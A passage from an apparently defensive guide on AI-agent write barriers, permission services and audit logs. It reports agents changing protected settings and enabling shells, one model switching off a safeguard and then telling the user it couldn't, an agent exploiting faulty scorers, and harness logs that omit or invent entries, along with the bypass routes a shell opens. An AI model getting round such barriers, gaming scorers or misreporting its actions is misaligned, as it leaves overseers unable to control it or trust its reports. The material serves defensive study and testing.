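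Without protection, the model saved a protected value in 25 of 72 cases (35%). In 17 of them the user had named the change, so it is debatable whether the agent was widening its own authority or just following instructions. The 8 indirect cases are clearer because nobody had mentioned the setting. The model opened the agent to the local network in 5 of 6 runs of the wifi request. These changes showed no sign of power-seeking, as each did what the user had literally asked. All 24 attempts to reproduce the original incident failed.

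Each prompt stopped only the requests that shared its vocabulary. When the instructions named the fields, the model refused every direct request, but it changed a protected field in all six runs of a request about a password manager. When the instructions described effects, the pattern reversed. Hossain and Mahmud conclude that the model compares the prohibition with the words of the request rather than with the effect of the change. A team that tests its prompt with requests in the prompt's own words will therefore overestimate the protection.

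Each type had only six wordings, and repeated runs of one wording tend to agree, so the 36 cases provide weaker evidence than 36 independent cases would. From the second model call onwards, a bug in Dispach also placed the user's message after the agent's own actions. Hossain and Mahmud have since fixed it, but all these results predate the fix. Still, the same pattern appeared in a small trial with two Claude models, which saved protected values in 13 of 22 cases without the barrier and in none of 24 with it.

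The barrier did not visibly reduce useful changes. The controls succeeded in 42 of 67 cases (63%) with the barrier and 21 of 36 (58%) without it. Most failures occurred because the model couldn't find the right setting.

### Why attempts must be counted

With the barrier in place, the two main models attempted a protected write in 65 of 167 cases, and none of those writes were saved. If the models had made no attempts, the lack of saved writes would not show whether the barrier worked.

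In an earlier test of Dispach, six web pages containing hostile instructions caused no harmful writes in three runs. But the models never attempted a harmful write, so the runs did not test Dispach's check on writes.

Under the trial-count formula, a clean record would rule out failure rates above 1.8% if all 167 cases counted as independent trials of the barrier. Only 65 do, so the record rules out only rates above 4.5%. For a barrier made of a few fixed rules, reading the code is better evidence than either figure, but the attempts do show that the models' writes reached that code.

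Hossain and Mahmud took two precautions that other teams can copy. Before calling any model, they checked that each protected field could be changed when the barrier was off, so that a broken test wouldn't look like a refusal. They also identified attempts from the tool's input and results from the saved file, never from the model's reply. In one case, the model switched off a safeguard and then told the user it couldn't.

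Attempted writes also show how often people want a change that the barrier forbids. With the normal tool descriptions, the model attempted a protected write in response to 25 of 36 direct requests. If owners often make such requests and have no quick way to get approval, some will probably remove the barrier.

### Why a shell defeats a barrier in one tool

Dispach's barrier checks only changes made through the settings tool. An agent with a shell can bypass it by rewriting the settings file with any ordinary program. Hossain and Mahmud therefore limit their guarantee to the tool and warn that anyone relying on it must not give the agent a shell.

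The write barrier doesn't prevent the agent from getting a shell, because a shell counts as a capability field, which the agent may change. Yet a shell gives the agent more authority than most of the protected fields would. In a test with adversarial requests, the smaller model turned the shell on in 5 of 17 cases because it was enabling every tool it knew about.

A coding agent completes fewer tasks without a shell. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent harness developed at Amazon and tests it on 37 programming tasks. The agent succeeded at least once in three attempts on 41.7% of tasks with a shell, but on only 27.0% when restricted to tools whose effects the harness could undo or had limited beforehand. Claude Code reached 59.5% with the same model and its permission checks off, so the harness itself also needs work. A team that wants its coding agent to keep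 the shell has to put the barrier where the shell can't bypass it.

### Where a barrier can sit

| Place | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside one tool | Forbidden changes made with that tool, with a helpful explanation | Changes by any other route |
| File permissions, enforced by the operating system | Writes to a protected file by the agent or any program it starts | Limits stored elsewhere, such as a cloud role |
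| A separate process that holds the settings | Any change that breaks its rules, including limits shared by several agents | Changes that the agent can make directly with its own credentials |
| Read-only storage, or storage the agent's computer can't reach | All changes from inside the agent's environment | Faults in what it stores, since it protects a bad test as well as a good one |

Claude Code combines the first two. According to Anthropic, the program enforces its permission rules itself, and instructions in a prompt can't change what it allows. University of Vermont guidance says these rules govern the built-in file tools, while the operating system's sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs, governs the shell. The tools and the shell can reach the same files, so a file protected from one may still be open to the other. Anthropic says the sandbox also covers every program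 the shell starts, but according to lecture slides from UT Austin, it is off until the user turns it on.

Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write in the project folder by default. When a user chooses a sandbox mode, Claude Code saves the choice in a settings file in that folder. The sandbox therefore needs to block writes to particular files, or the agent could change its own limits.

OpenAI's Codex makes such an exception for the folder with a project's version history, which stays read-only even where the agent may write to everything around it. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Split Permissions*, reports that Codex also protects its own settings folder, whatever the user's policy allows. This protection matters because a single setting in that folder can turn on network access for the agent's commands. Teams can add further exceptions, such as a folder that the agent may read but not change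 (OpenAI, *Permissions*).

A user can still switch some protections off. Claude Code's bypass mode, for example, skips prompts even for writes to protected paths. An organisation can prevent this by restricting the available modes. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows a separate requirements file that permits only two sandbox modes, both of which keep the agent confined. The ordinary settings can't grant more access than this file allows, provided that the agent can't write to the requirements file either.

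The safest way to protect tests is to keep them entirely out of the agent's reach. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits its own harness. The scoring programs, hidden test data and credentials are never in the environment where the agent runs, so it cannot read or change them. If an edit changes even one byte of a protected file, the system rejects the edit before scoring it. The system also sends edits that produce unusually large gains to review instead of applying them. Even so, two of the scoring programs had faults that the agent could exploit for a full round before the operator fixed them.

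### The same check on every route

An agent can often make the same change in several ways, and most known bypasses of write barriers use a route that nobody thought to check. In *Metis*, Yu (2026) describes an agent runtime that sends every registered tool call through one permission gate. A team then has to write each rule only once, and calls to newly registered tools are checked too.

Yu tested the gate on five ways of making a change: the built-in writing tool, the shell, an alternative name for a tool, an external tool server, and a server loaded by a plugin. For each, Yu proposed one change the policy allowed and one it forbade. All ten of the gate's decisions were correct, but the test covered only decisions and made none of the changes. Ten handwritten cases also can't show how the gate would handle an unfamiliar shell command.

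In another test, a sub-agent received a copy of the gate and a shortened list of tools. The gate blocked a forbidden action, and the sub-agent could see none of five tools that could have helped it escape its limits. When Yu removed both protections, the action went through and all five tools appeared. Yu removed the protections together, so the result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

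A gate shared by all tools depends on how each tool is described. If a plugin's tool is described as read-only but also writes files, the gate will treat those writes as reads. Outside services can also make changes without going back through the gate. File permissions are a useful second barrier for a settings file because they apply to the write itself, however the tool is described.

### Changes that cannot mention the evaluator

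Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, lets a system change its own policy but restricts the format of those changes. In Soni's runtime, Antahkarana, a proposal can alter a policy threshold or add a blocked category, but the format has no way to refer to the tests, the code that limits changes or the program that verifies them.

The AI system can propose changes only through a form with fixed fields. The form has a field for a new spending limit but none for the evaluator, so a proposal to change the evaluator is not valid input. A validator that reads free text would have to recognise every forbidden request. The restriction holds only if the program that reads the form does not treat a threshold, such as the spending limit, as a command or a file name.

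Antahkarana then compares the proposed policy with the current one. The system can apply a change by itself if the change tightens the policy and passes the tests, but a human must approve a change that loosens the policy. The runtime makes this comparison mechanically, regardless of how the proposer describes the change. The proposer must also predict what the change will do on recorded cases, and the runtime closes the proposal if the prediction is wrong.

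In a demonstration, the system lowered its threshold for notifying a human from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59. This counts as tightening, but the extra notices could cause approval fatigue. An attacker could also feed the system false near misses until the policy was so strict that no work got done. Automatic tightening therefore needs its own limit, or at least a notice to someone who can reverse it.

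Soni checks the rules on small models of the system with at most 291 possible states. For every rule, Soni also builds deliberately broken versions and requires the checker to find the fault, which guards against a checker that always reports success. The proofs don't cover the learned component that produces the risk scores or verify the full program. Soni's own tests produced all the results.

### Approval tied to the exact file

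A list of protected files isn't enough for files that an agent legitimately edits and a computer later executes, such as the build instructions a coding agent often has to change. In L3M, the agent may write these instructions and a human approves them. L3M stores the approval, a hash of the bytes the human read, where no agent can write.

1. The agent edits the build instructions.
2. A human reads them and approves them with a command that only a human can use. L3M hashes the instructions, the files they directly include and the scripts they call.
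3. Before each build, L3M computes the hash again and runs the instructions only if it matches.
4. After any later edit, even to a comment, L3M refuses to build until a human approves the new version.

Eisenach and colleagues compare this to a rule for computer memory that lets a program write to a page or execute it, but not both. Similarly, the agent can write the instructions but can't approve them. The hash doesn't cover the source code that the instructions compile, and compiling can run code, so the build still needs a sandbox.

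The developers wrote L3M in Lean, a language whose compiler can check mathematical proofs about a program. The table lists the main properties that matter for a write barrier.

| What the proofs cover | What they assume or leave out |
|---|---|
| No agent can issue a grant to itself, and a new sub-agent's grant never exceeds its parent's | The bound on whole families of agents doesn't cover a wider grant that a human issues later |
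| When an agent starts, L3M creates access tokens only for the authority in its grant | Automatic checks on the source code prevent forged tokens, but no proof does |
| A new tool written by the agent may directly name only approved operations | No proof shows that malicious code can't affect the computer while L3M loads it |
| L3M can restore a file to its state before a recorded edit | The storage system returns the same bytes that L3M saved |

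Each proof covers a single check, and Eisenach and colleagues argue only informally that the checks work together. They trust the Lean compiler, the Linux operating system and the human who writes the first grant. The proofs also don't apply to an agent with an unrestricted shell, which could edit its own grant with one command unless the review of that command blocked it.

Proofs can become a target too. L3M will not build a version of itself that violates a proved property, but it will build one in which someone has weakened the property. For experiments on the harness, Eisenach and colleagues therefore want someone else to hold the specification and evaluation criteria under a separate grant.

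### Memory and learned skills

Files that few people think of as settings can also preserve authority. An agent might save a password in its notes during one task and use it in the next, after the grant has ended. It might write that an engineer has agreed to skip confirmations, and an agent in a later session could treat the note as approval. A skill that the agent wrote when it only had permission to run tests might run months later in a session with permission to deploy.

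*Layered Mutability* (2026) argues that people can't safely govern such an agent by watching only its surface, because its memory and other stored state can change faster than anyone notices while its visible instructions stay the same. The argument draws on a few systems and one preliminary experiment, so how often this happens in practice is unknown.

The enforcement point should look up each grant in its own records, which the agent can't write to, and never accept a note as evidence of approval. Passwords and other credentials should stay outside the agent's environment, where a separate process uses them on its behalf. L3M filters text resembling credentials out of tool output, but Eisenach and colleagues don't count the filter as a barrier because an agent that can read a key may be able to copy it elsewhere.

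An agent needs writable memory to learn, so the barrier belongs between a draft and anything that later sessions or other agents will rely on. In L3M, each agent works with its own copy of the instructions and memories that define its role. It may edit that copy, but only a human can publish changes to the shared version, which becomes part of other agents' instructions. The agent's own copy can still influence its later work, so deployment sessions need a stricter rule.

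A team can combine the safeguards in these designs into a procedure for promoting a note or skill:

1. Record where it came from. A note based on a stranger's bug report needs closer reading than one based on a test result, and the record should show every source.
2. State what it needs. In L3M, a program that the agent writes as a new tool must declare the kinds of access it uses, and it gets only access that the agent already has. Yu's runtime likewise doesn't let a skill's text create a second route to authority.
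3. Test it with cases the agent can't change. Soni's acceptance rule requires a real gain on verified answers and rejects results from outdated tests. In one trial, it rejected a change that only made the model more confident.
4. Have a person read the exact version and approve it with a signature or hash. Antahkarana runs a skill only if it carries a signed description of its abilities from its publisher.
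5. Keep the old version and a list of everything derived from the new one. If the skill turns out to contain a planted instruction, the team has to remove the summaries and other skills based on it too.

Soni checked the last rule on a model with 273 states, in which deleting a memory always deleted every record derived from it. A real agent may also have copied the information into a code comment or an email, where the memory system doesn't track it.

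This procedure would be excessive for a harmless note about code style. The team could let such notes take effect immediately in editing and testing sessions, and require promotion only before a deployment session loads them.

### The deployment agent's barrier

The deployment agent needs its shell to edit and test the repository, so a write barrier in a single tool isn't enough. The team keeps the grant and the enforcement point on a separate service in its own cloud account, and uses file permissions inside the agent's environment.

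| Protected item | Where it sits | What the agent may do | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grant, with its limits, current stage and end date | The permission service | Read it and submit proposals | The service owner, from her own account |
| The enforcement point and the deployment credential | The permission service | Request a deployment | Engineers outside the deployment team, with the service owner's approval |
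| The build and deployment instructions | The repository, with an approved hash stored in the permission service | Propose edits, which cancel the approval | An engineer who has read the new version |
| The release tests that the enforcement point relies on | A separate repository, which only the test machine can read | See the results | The team that ran the rehearsal |
| The harness, its settings and the standing instructions | Read-only files | Read them and propose changes | An engineer, subject to the grant's rules on changes to the agent |
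| Memory and skills for deployment sessions | Read-only files | Write drafts in another folder | An engineer who promotes a draft |

The agent can still write and edit tests in its own repository. Those tests help it find mistakes, but the enforcement point doesn't accept them as evidence for a release. The team that ran the rehearsal has to spend some time every week updating the separate tests, because new features make them outdated.

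The code the agent deploys runs outside the agent's sandbox, so the agent could use it to bypass the barrier. If the orders service's credentials could change the grant database, the agent could move its grant's end date by including an instruction in an ordinary release. The separate cloud account is meant to prevent this, and the orders service must have no access to it. A reviewer should also reject any release that tries to contact the permission service.

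The engineers need a stop command that works without the agent's cooperation. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code under a rule that nothing it writes may delay the operator's emergency stop. The rule is in the agent's standing instructions, and an instruction alone can't guarantee that the stop will work. For the deployment agent, the stop command goes to the permission service, which withdraws the deployment credential even if the agent is still running.

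Before the grant begins, another team should test the barrier in a copy of the whole system. The team tries to make a forbidden change to each of the six protected items by every route available to the agent: the file tools, the shell, a code merge, a sub-agent and a deployed release. It first tries all 30 combinations with the barrier off and discards those that fail. It then turns the barrier on and repeats the rest, along with some permitted changes that should succeed.

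The testers should also give the agent ordinary requests whose easiest solution is a forbidden change, such as "make sure tonight's fix doesn't get stuck behind the daily limit". Somebody who hasn't seen the agent's instructions should write these requests, so that they don't repeat the instructions' wording. If the agent never attempts a forbidden change, the requests haven't tested the barrier, and the results from the 30 combinations are the only evidence of whether it works.

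When the barrier blocks a change, it should send the agent the name of the protected setting and instructions for submitting a proposal. The models in Hossain and Mahmud's study often passed such explanations on to the user, who could then decide what to do. If the permission service is unavailable or can't read the grant, new deployments should be blocked. The engineer on call can still deploy an urgent fix by hand without lifting the barrier.

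## Auditing grants and refusals

The permission service keeps the deployment agent's grant where the agent can't edit it. Its records also let an auditor check whether people followed the procedure. For any deployment, the auditor should be able to find who asked for the authority, what they proposed, which version of the agent the evaluators tested, who approved the request, what the approver granted, what the agent did and when the grant ended.

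Most organisations record much less. As Michael Scott of Immuta told Help Net Security, a log showing that a service account read sensitive data doesn't record who authorised the access or why.

### The record of one deployment

Suppose an auditor starts work after the grant has ended and picks a release from day 35.

| Question | Entry | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The head of the deployment team submitted proposal 12 from her own account. | The permission service |
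| What did she propose? | Up to 10 deployments of the orders service in any 24 hours and 900 in total, for 90 days, because tested fixes wait until an engineer is free. The entry includes the full text. | The permission service |
| Which version did the evaluators test? | Version 3 of the agent, with digests of its instructions, tools and harness, and the provider's label for the model. It completed 299 clean trials under stated conditions. | The evaluators, who sign it |
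| Who approved? | The service owner opened the proposal at 10:05 and confirmed it with her security key at 11:02. | The permission service |
| What did she grant? | The proposal as written, in stages. On day 35 the agent could deploy ten times in 24 hours, but an engineer had to confirm database changes. | The permission service |
| What did the agent do? | At 14:02, version 3 deployed release 8c1f under this grant, its 71st deployment. An engineer had reviewed that release, which did not change the database's structure. | The enforcement point and, separately, the production platform |
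| When did the grant end? | At the end of day 90, when the permission service revoked the credential. It refused another request the next morning. | The permission service |

Removing one field at a time shows why the auditor needs each of them.

| Missing field | What the auditor can no longer tell |
|---|---|
| The requester | Whether the same person asked for the authority and approved it |
| The proposal's text and reason | Whether the owner granted more than the team wanted, and whether the purpose still applied on day 35 |
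| The tested version | Whether the 299 trials are evidence about the agent that made this deployment |
| The approver | Whether anyone entitled to accept the risk did so |
| The times of opening and confirming | Whether the owner had time to read the proposal, and whether she approved it before the agent first deployed |
| The limits and the current stage | Whether the agent was allowed to make this deployment on that day |
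| The release's identifier | Whether the agent deployed the release that the engineer had reviewed |
| The grant's number in the deployment entry | Which grant, if any, covered the deployment |
| The end of the grant | Whether the agent still had permission on day 91 |

Audit records can easily omit details of the action. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a current draft standard for agent authorisation lists seven minimum audit fields. These include the action the agent requested, but not details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. Nelson's draft protocol does better by requiring each entry for an action to give the action's destination, a digest of its content and a digest of the receipt that authorised it.

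A gap in the record doesn't prove that anyone broke the rules. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The firm's policy requires each email with an attachment to have a recorded grant that specifies the recipient and the file. For one email, there is no grant in the agent's log, and a storage migration has destroyed the authorisation server's log for that hour. The auditor can't tell whether a grant existed and should report the lost log as a separate failing.

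Another email in the case went to a press address after a user clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window. This time the authorisation server's log is complete and contains no grant, so the firm broke its policy. The click doesn't count as a grant because only the agent's own interface recorded it. This one email disproves the claim that every email complied. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every email in the period to a grant.

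Refusals need log entries as detailed as those for approvals, including the rule that led to the refusal. Otherwise the auditor can't tell whether a request that succeeded on Friday was the same one that failed four times on Thursday.

### Chained logs and single-use tokens

An auditor also has to know that nobody has changed the entries since the system wrote them. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, specifies a system that checks each action an agent proposes and keeps a tamper-evident log, or ledger, of its decisions. Each entry's digest depends on the previous one:

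hₙ = SHA-256(eₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the content of entry n and hₙ is its digest. Suppose entry 5,000 records the deployment on day 35, and someone later changes the release number in that entry. The digest of entry 5,000 changes, which changes the digest of every later entry. An auditor who recomputes the chain from the beginning will find the first mismatch at entry 5,000.

Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and hide the change by recomputing every later digest in the chain. Deleting the latest entries is even easier, because the shorter chain is still valid. Fernandez's system also signs each entry with the institution's private key, so an outsider can't forge one. But an institution that holds its own key can rewrite its log and sign it again.

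The remedy is to regularly give the latest digest to someone outside the institution's control. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions from a separate computer, provides this digest on request so that operators can store it where nobody can overwrite it. If the permission service sends its latest digest there every midnight, an attacker can change only the current day's entries without detection.

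A permanent log may conflict with a duty to delete personal data. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by chaining digests of sensitive content instead of the encrypted content itself. Operators can erase the content after a set period, and the chain still shows what was decided.

Fernandez links the log to the actions with execution tokens, each of which allows one action once:

1. The agent requests an action. The system approves it, refuses it or refers it to a human, and records the decision in all three cases.
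2. If it approves the action, it issues a token that is valid for a short time, for that action on that resource.
3. The system that carries out the action accepts the token once and reports that the agent has used it. Any second attempt fails.
4. The ledger records this use.

If the ledger can't save an entry, the token counts as never issued, so every approved action should have a record. An auditor can compare the tokens issued with the tokens used. An unused token usually means an approved action never happened, and a deployment without a token means something bypassed the check.

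Fernandez acknowledges that the ledger only provides evidence, while the token restricts the agent. The paper, which comes from a company that promotes the protocol, is inconsistent about how finished the ledger is. It describes the chained ledger as part of the current specification but lists tamper-evident storage as "planned" in its deployment advice.

### What an intact log leaves out

If the deployment agent found an old production key and used it directly, the permission service would have nothing to record, and its log would still be intact with every signature valid. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes another tamper-evident log for agents and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The log protects the entries it receives but doesn't guarantee that every event reaches it.

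Zhao proves that no method of checking such a log can solve this problem. An agent that makes two permitted deployments can produce the same log as one that also makes a third, forbidden deployment and leaves it out. No rule based only on the log can distinguish the two cases. Signatures and digests don't help, because they are identical too.

Besides the permission service's log, the auditor needs a second record that the agent can't avoid creating. For deployments, the production platform keeps its own list of every release that went live. The auditor should check each record for releases missing from the other. A release missing from the log may have bypassed the barrier, while a logged release that the platform doesn't list may never have happened.

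A mismatch still needs an explanation. In Zhao's case, the mail gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log shows three. People and the agent share the account, so a person may have sent the fourth. The engineer on call will sometimes deploy urgent fixes by hand, and she should do so from an account the agent never uses.

An auditor cannot tell from a log whether an approval was wise. The record of the deployment grant shows that the service owner approved the proposal after 57 minutes, but she may have misunderstood it or spent most of that time on something else. The auditor can give the same proposal and evidence to another experienced owner, without revealing the decision or what happened afterwards. If the second owner would have refused, the two owners should discuss why. Judging the approval by its outcome would be unfair, since a careful decision can still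 lead to a bad release.

### Why the agent must not write its own record

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness wrote the record. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that produced it.

The researchers then added a chain of digests to one harness's log and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a model reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the false entries after the harness wrote them.

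Records can also be wrong without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent three, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, rejected replies were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs, and nothing in those records indicated a gap.

Careful reading is a weak defence against altered records. In one study, researchers made a small change to each of 115 records. The best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. The changes were designed to be hard to spot, so cruder ones would probably be easier to catch.

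Keeping a second record worked much better. Software outside the harness logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, and a program compared this log with the harness's own. On new runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. However, the tests used 14 tasks in a sandbox, and a production system has more routes to cover.

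Summaries create a similar problem. When the researchers asked one AI reader only what happened in the 14 runs with an invented sentence, it repeated the sentence as the agent's own report every time, but it flagged all 14 when they asked whether the record was faithful. An agent that summarises its own log can also leave out its refused requests, and the auditor may never look for them. If the log is too long to read, a separate model can summarise it, as long as every statement cites a log entry and the auditor checks some of them.

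The deployment team might want to hide a mistake even if the agent has no such motive, so neither should be able to write to the permission service's log, the evaluators' report or the platform's list of releases. The agent's own log is still worth keeping because it may explain why the agent chose a release, but it is only the agent's account. In Nelson's draft, the agent signs the entries for its own actions, so an auditor would need to compare them with another source.

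### How many grants to check

A program can compare every deployment with the limits in its grant, so there is no reason to check only a sample. But a person has to judge whether a grant had a good reason and adequate evidence, and a large company may have too many grants for anyone to read them all.

Suppose 1 grant in 500 is improper, for example because the approver had no right to approve it. By the same reasoning as for clean trials, the chance that n randomly chosen grants include at least one improper grant is:

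1 − (1 − 1/500)ⁿ

A sample must contain at least 1,497 grants to have a 95% chance of including an improper one. Reviewing that many at ten minutes each would take about 250 hours. A sample of 300 would have only a 45% chance of including an improper grant.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every improper grant in the sample. An auditor who recognises only half of them needs to check about 3,000 grants.

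The formula is accurate when the sample is a small part of the total. A company with 2,000 grants, four of them improper, needs to check about 1,050 for the same 95% chance. If it has 500 grants and one is improper, it needs to check 475, so it may as well check them all.

The auditor must choose which grants to inspect, because a team that chooses its own will tend to pick tidy ones. The list the auditor samples from must include every grant. Comparing that list with the permissions in force on the company's systems will reveal any that were never formally granted.

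Random sampling is a poor way to find a rare but dangerous grant. Suppose a company has 10,000 grants, of which 20 allow changes to production, and one of those 20 is improper. A random sample of 1,500 grants has a 15% chance of including the improper one. An auditor who carefully reads all 20 production grants is certain to read it, and the work takes perhaps 20 hours.

The auditor should check every grant that could cause serious or irreversible harm, such as access to customers' data, payments or production systems. The auditor should also check every grant that lets its holder change permissions, logs or tests, because the holder could use it to hide other improper grants. The auditor can randomly sample the many ordinary grants that remain.

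### Signs of a failing procedure

Some patterns are worth looking for in all the records, whether or not the grants are in the sample:

- Grants that nobody uses, or whose purpose has ended. If the deployment agent never made more than three deployments a day, its next grant doesn't need to allow ten. If the team has stopped developing the orders service, the grant should end now.
- Approvals within seconds. Nobody can read a full deployment proposal in eight seconds. One fast approval may be a mistake, but a steady run of them suggests approval fatigue.
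- Repeated refused requests. The agent may be looking for a way round a limit, or a team may be rewording its proposal until somebody accepts it. The limit may also be too strict for legitimate work. The number of attempts alone doesn't settle which, so the auditor has to read the requests.
- Active authority that differs from the record. Every night, a program can list what the agent's credentials actually allow and compare this with the grant. A difference means that someone changed the permissions by another route or that a withdrawal failed.
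- Approvals for something that later changed. An old approval attached to a new version is a fault, because the reviewer never saw that version.
- Missing entries or reviewers. Zabolotnii treats a missing record as a failure of the system, not as paperwork to complete later. An empty reviewer field means that nobody has approved the request yet.

Having no refusals can also be a bad sign. Fernandez tested this with 20 constructed requests. The system refused seven and referred seven to a human. He then added a filter that removed the risk information from the requests before they reached the system, and it approved all 20. The system was working correctly and reported no errors, so an auditor who looked only at its log might have concluded that the agent was behaving perfectly.

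To test whether the checks still worked, Fernandez submitted 60 versions of the requests with high-risk details added, and the system refused them all. The auditor of the deployment agent can do the same by occasionally submitting a request that should fail, such as a deployment of the billing service. These requests have to go through the same filters as real ones, or the test will miss the fault. The log should mark them as tests, and the production platform should be ready to block them if the enforcement point doesn't.

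When the auditor finds improper authority, the team should withdraw it under the rules in the grant before looking for the cause. The auditor should also search for other grants with the same approver, template or software fault, since improper grants often have a common cause.

### The EU's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The rules for high-risk systems have been delayed, so this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

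Article 12 does not specify who must write the records or which ones an auditor would need to verify a particular claim, such as that a person approved every action. A log that only the agent's harness writes might therefore satisfy the article's wording but leave an auditor unable to check the claim. Technical standards may add detail, but the European standard on logging was awaiting approval in late September 2026.

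The Act probably won't require a log for the deployment agent, but a company whose agent ranks job applicants will need one. That company should have a separate system record the agent's decisions from the start, because nobody can later reconstruct an event that neither the agent nor another system recorded.
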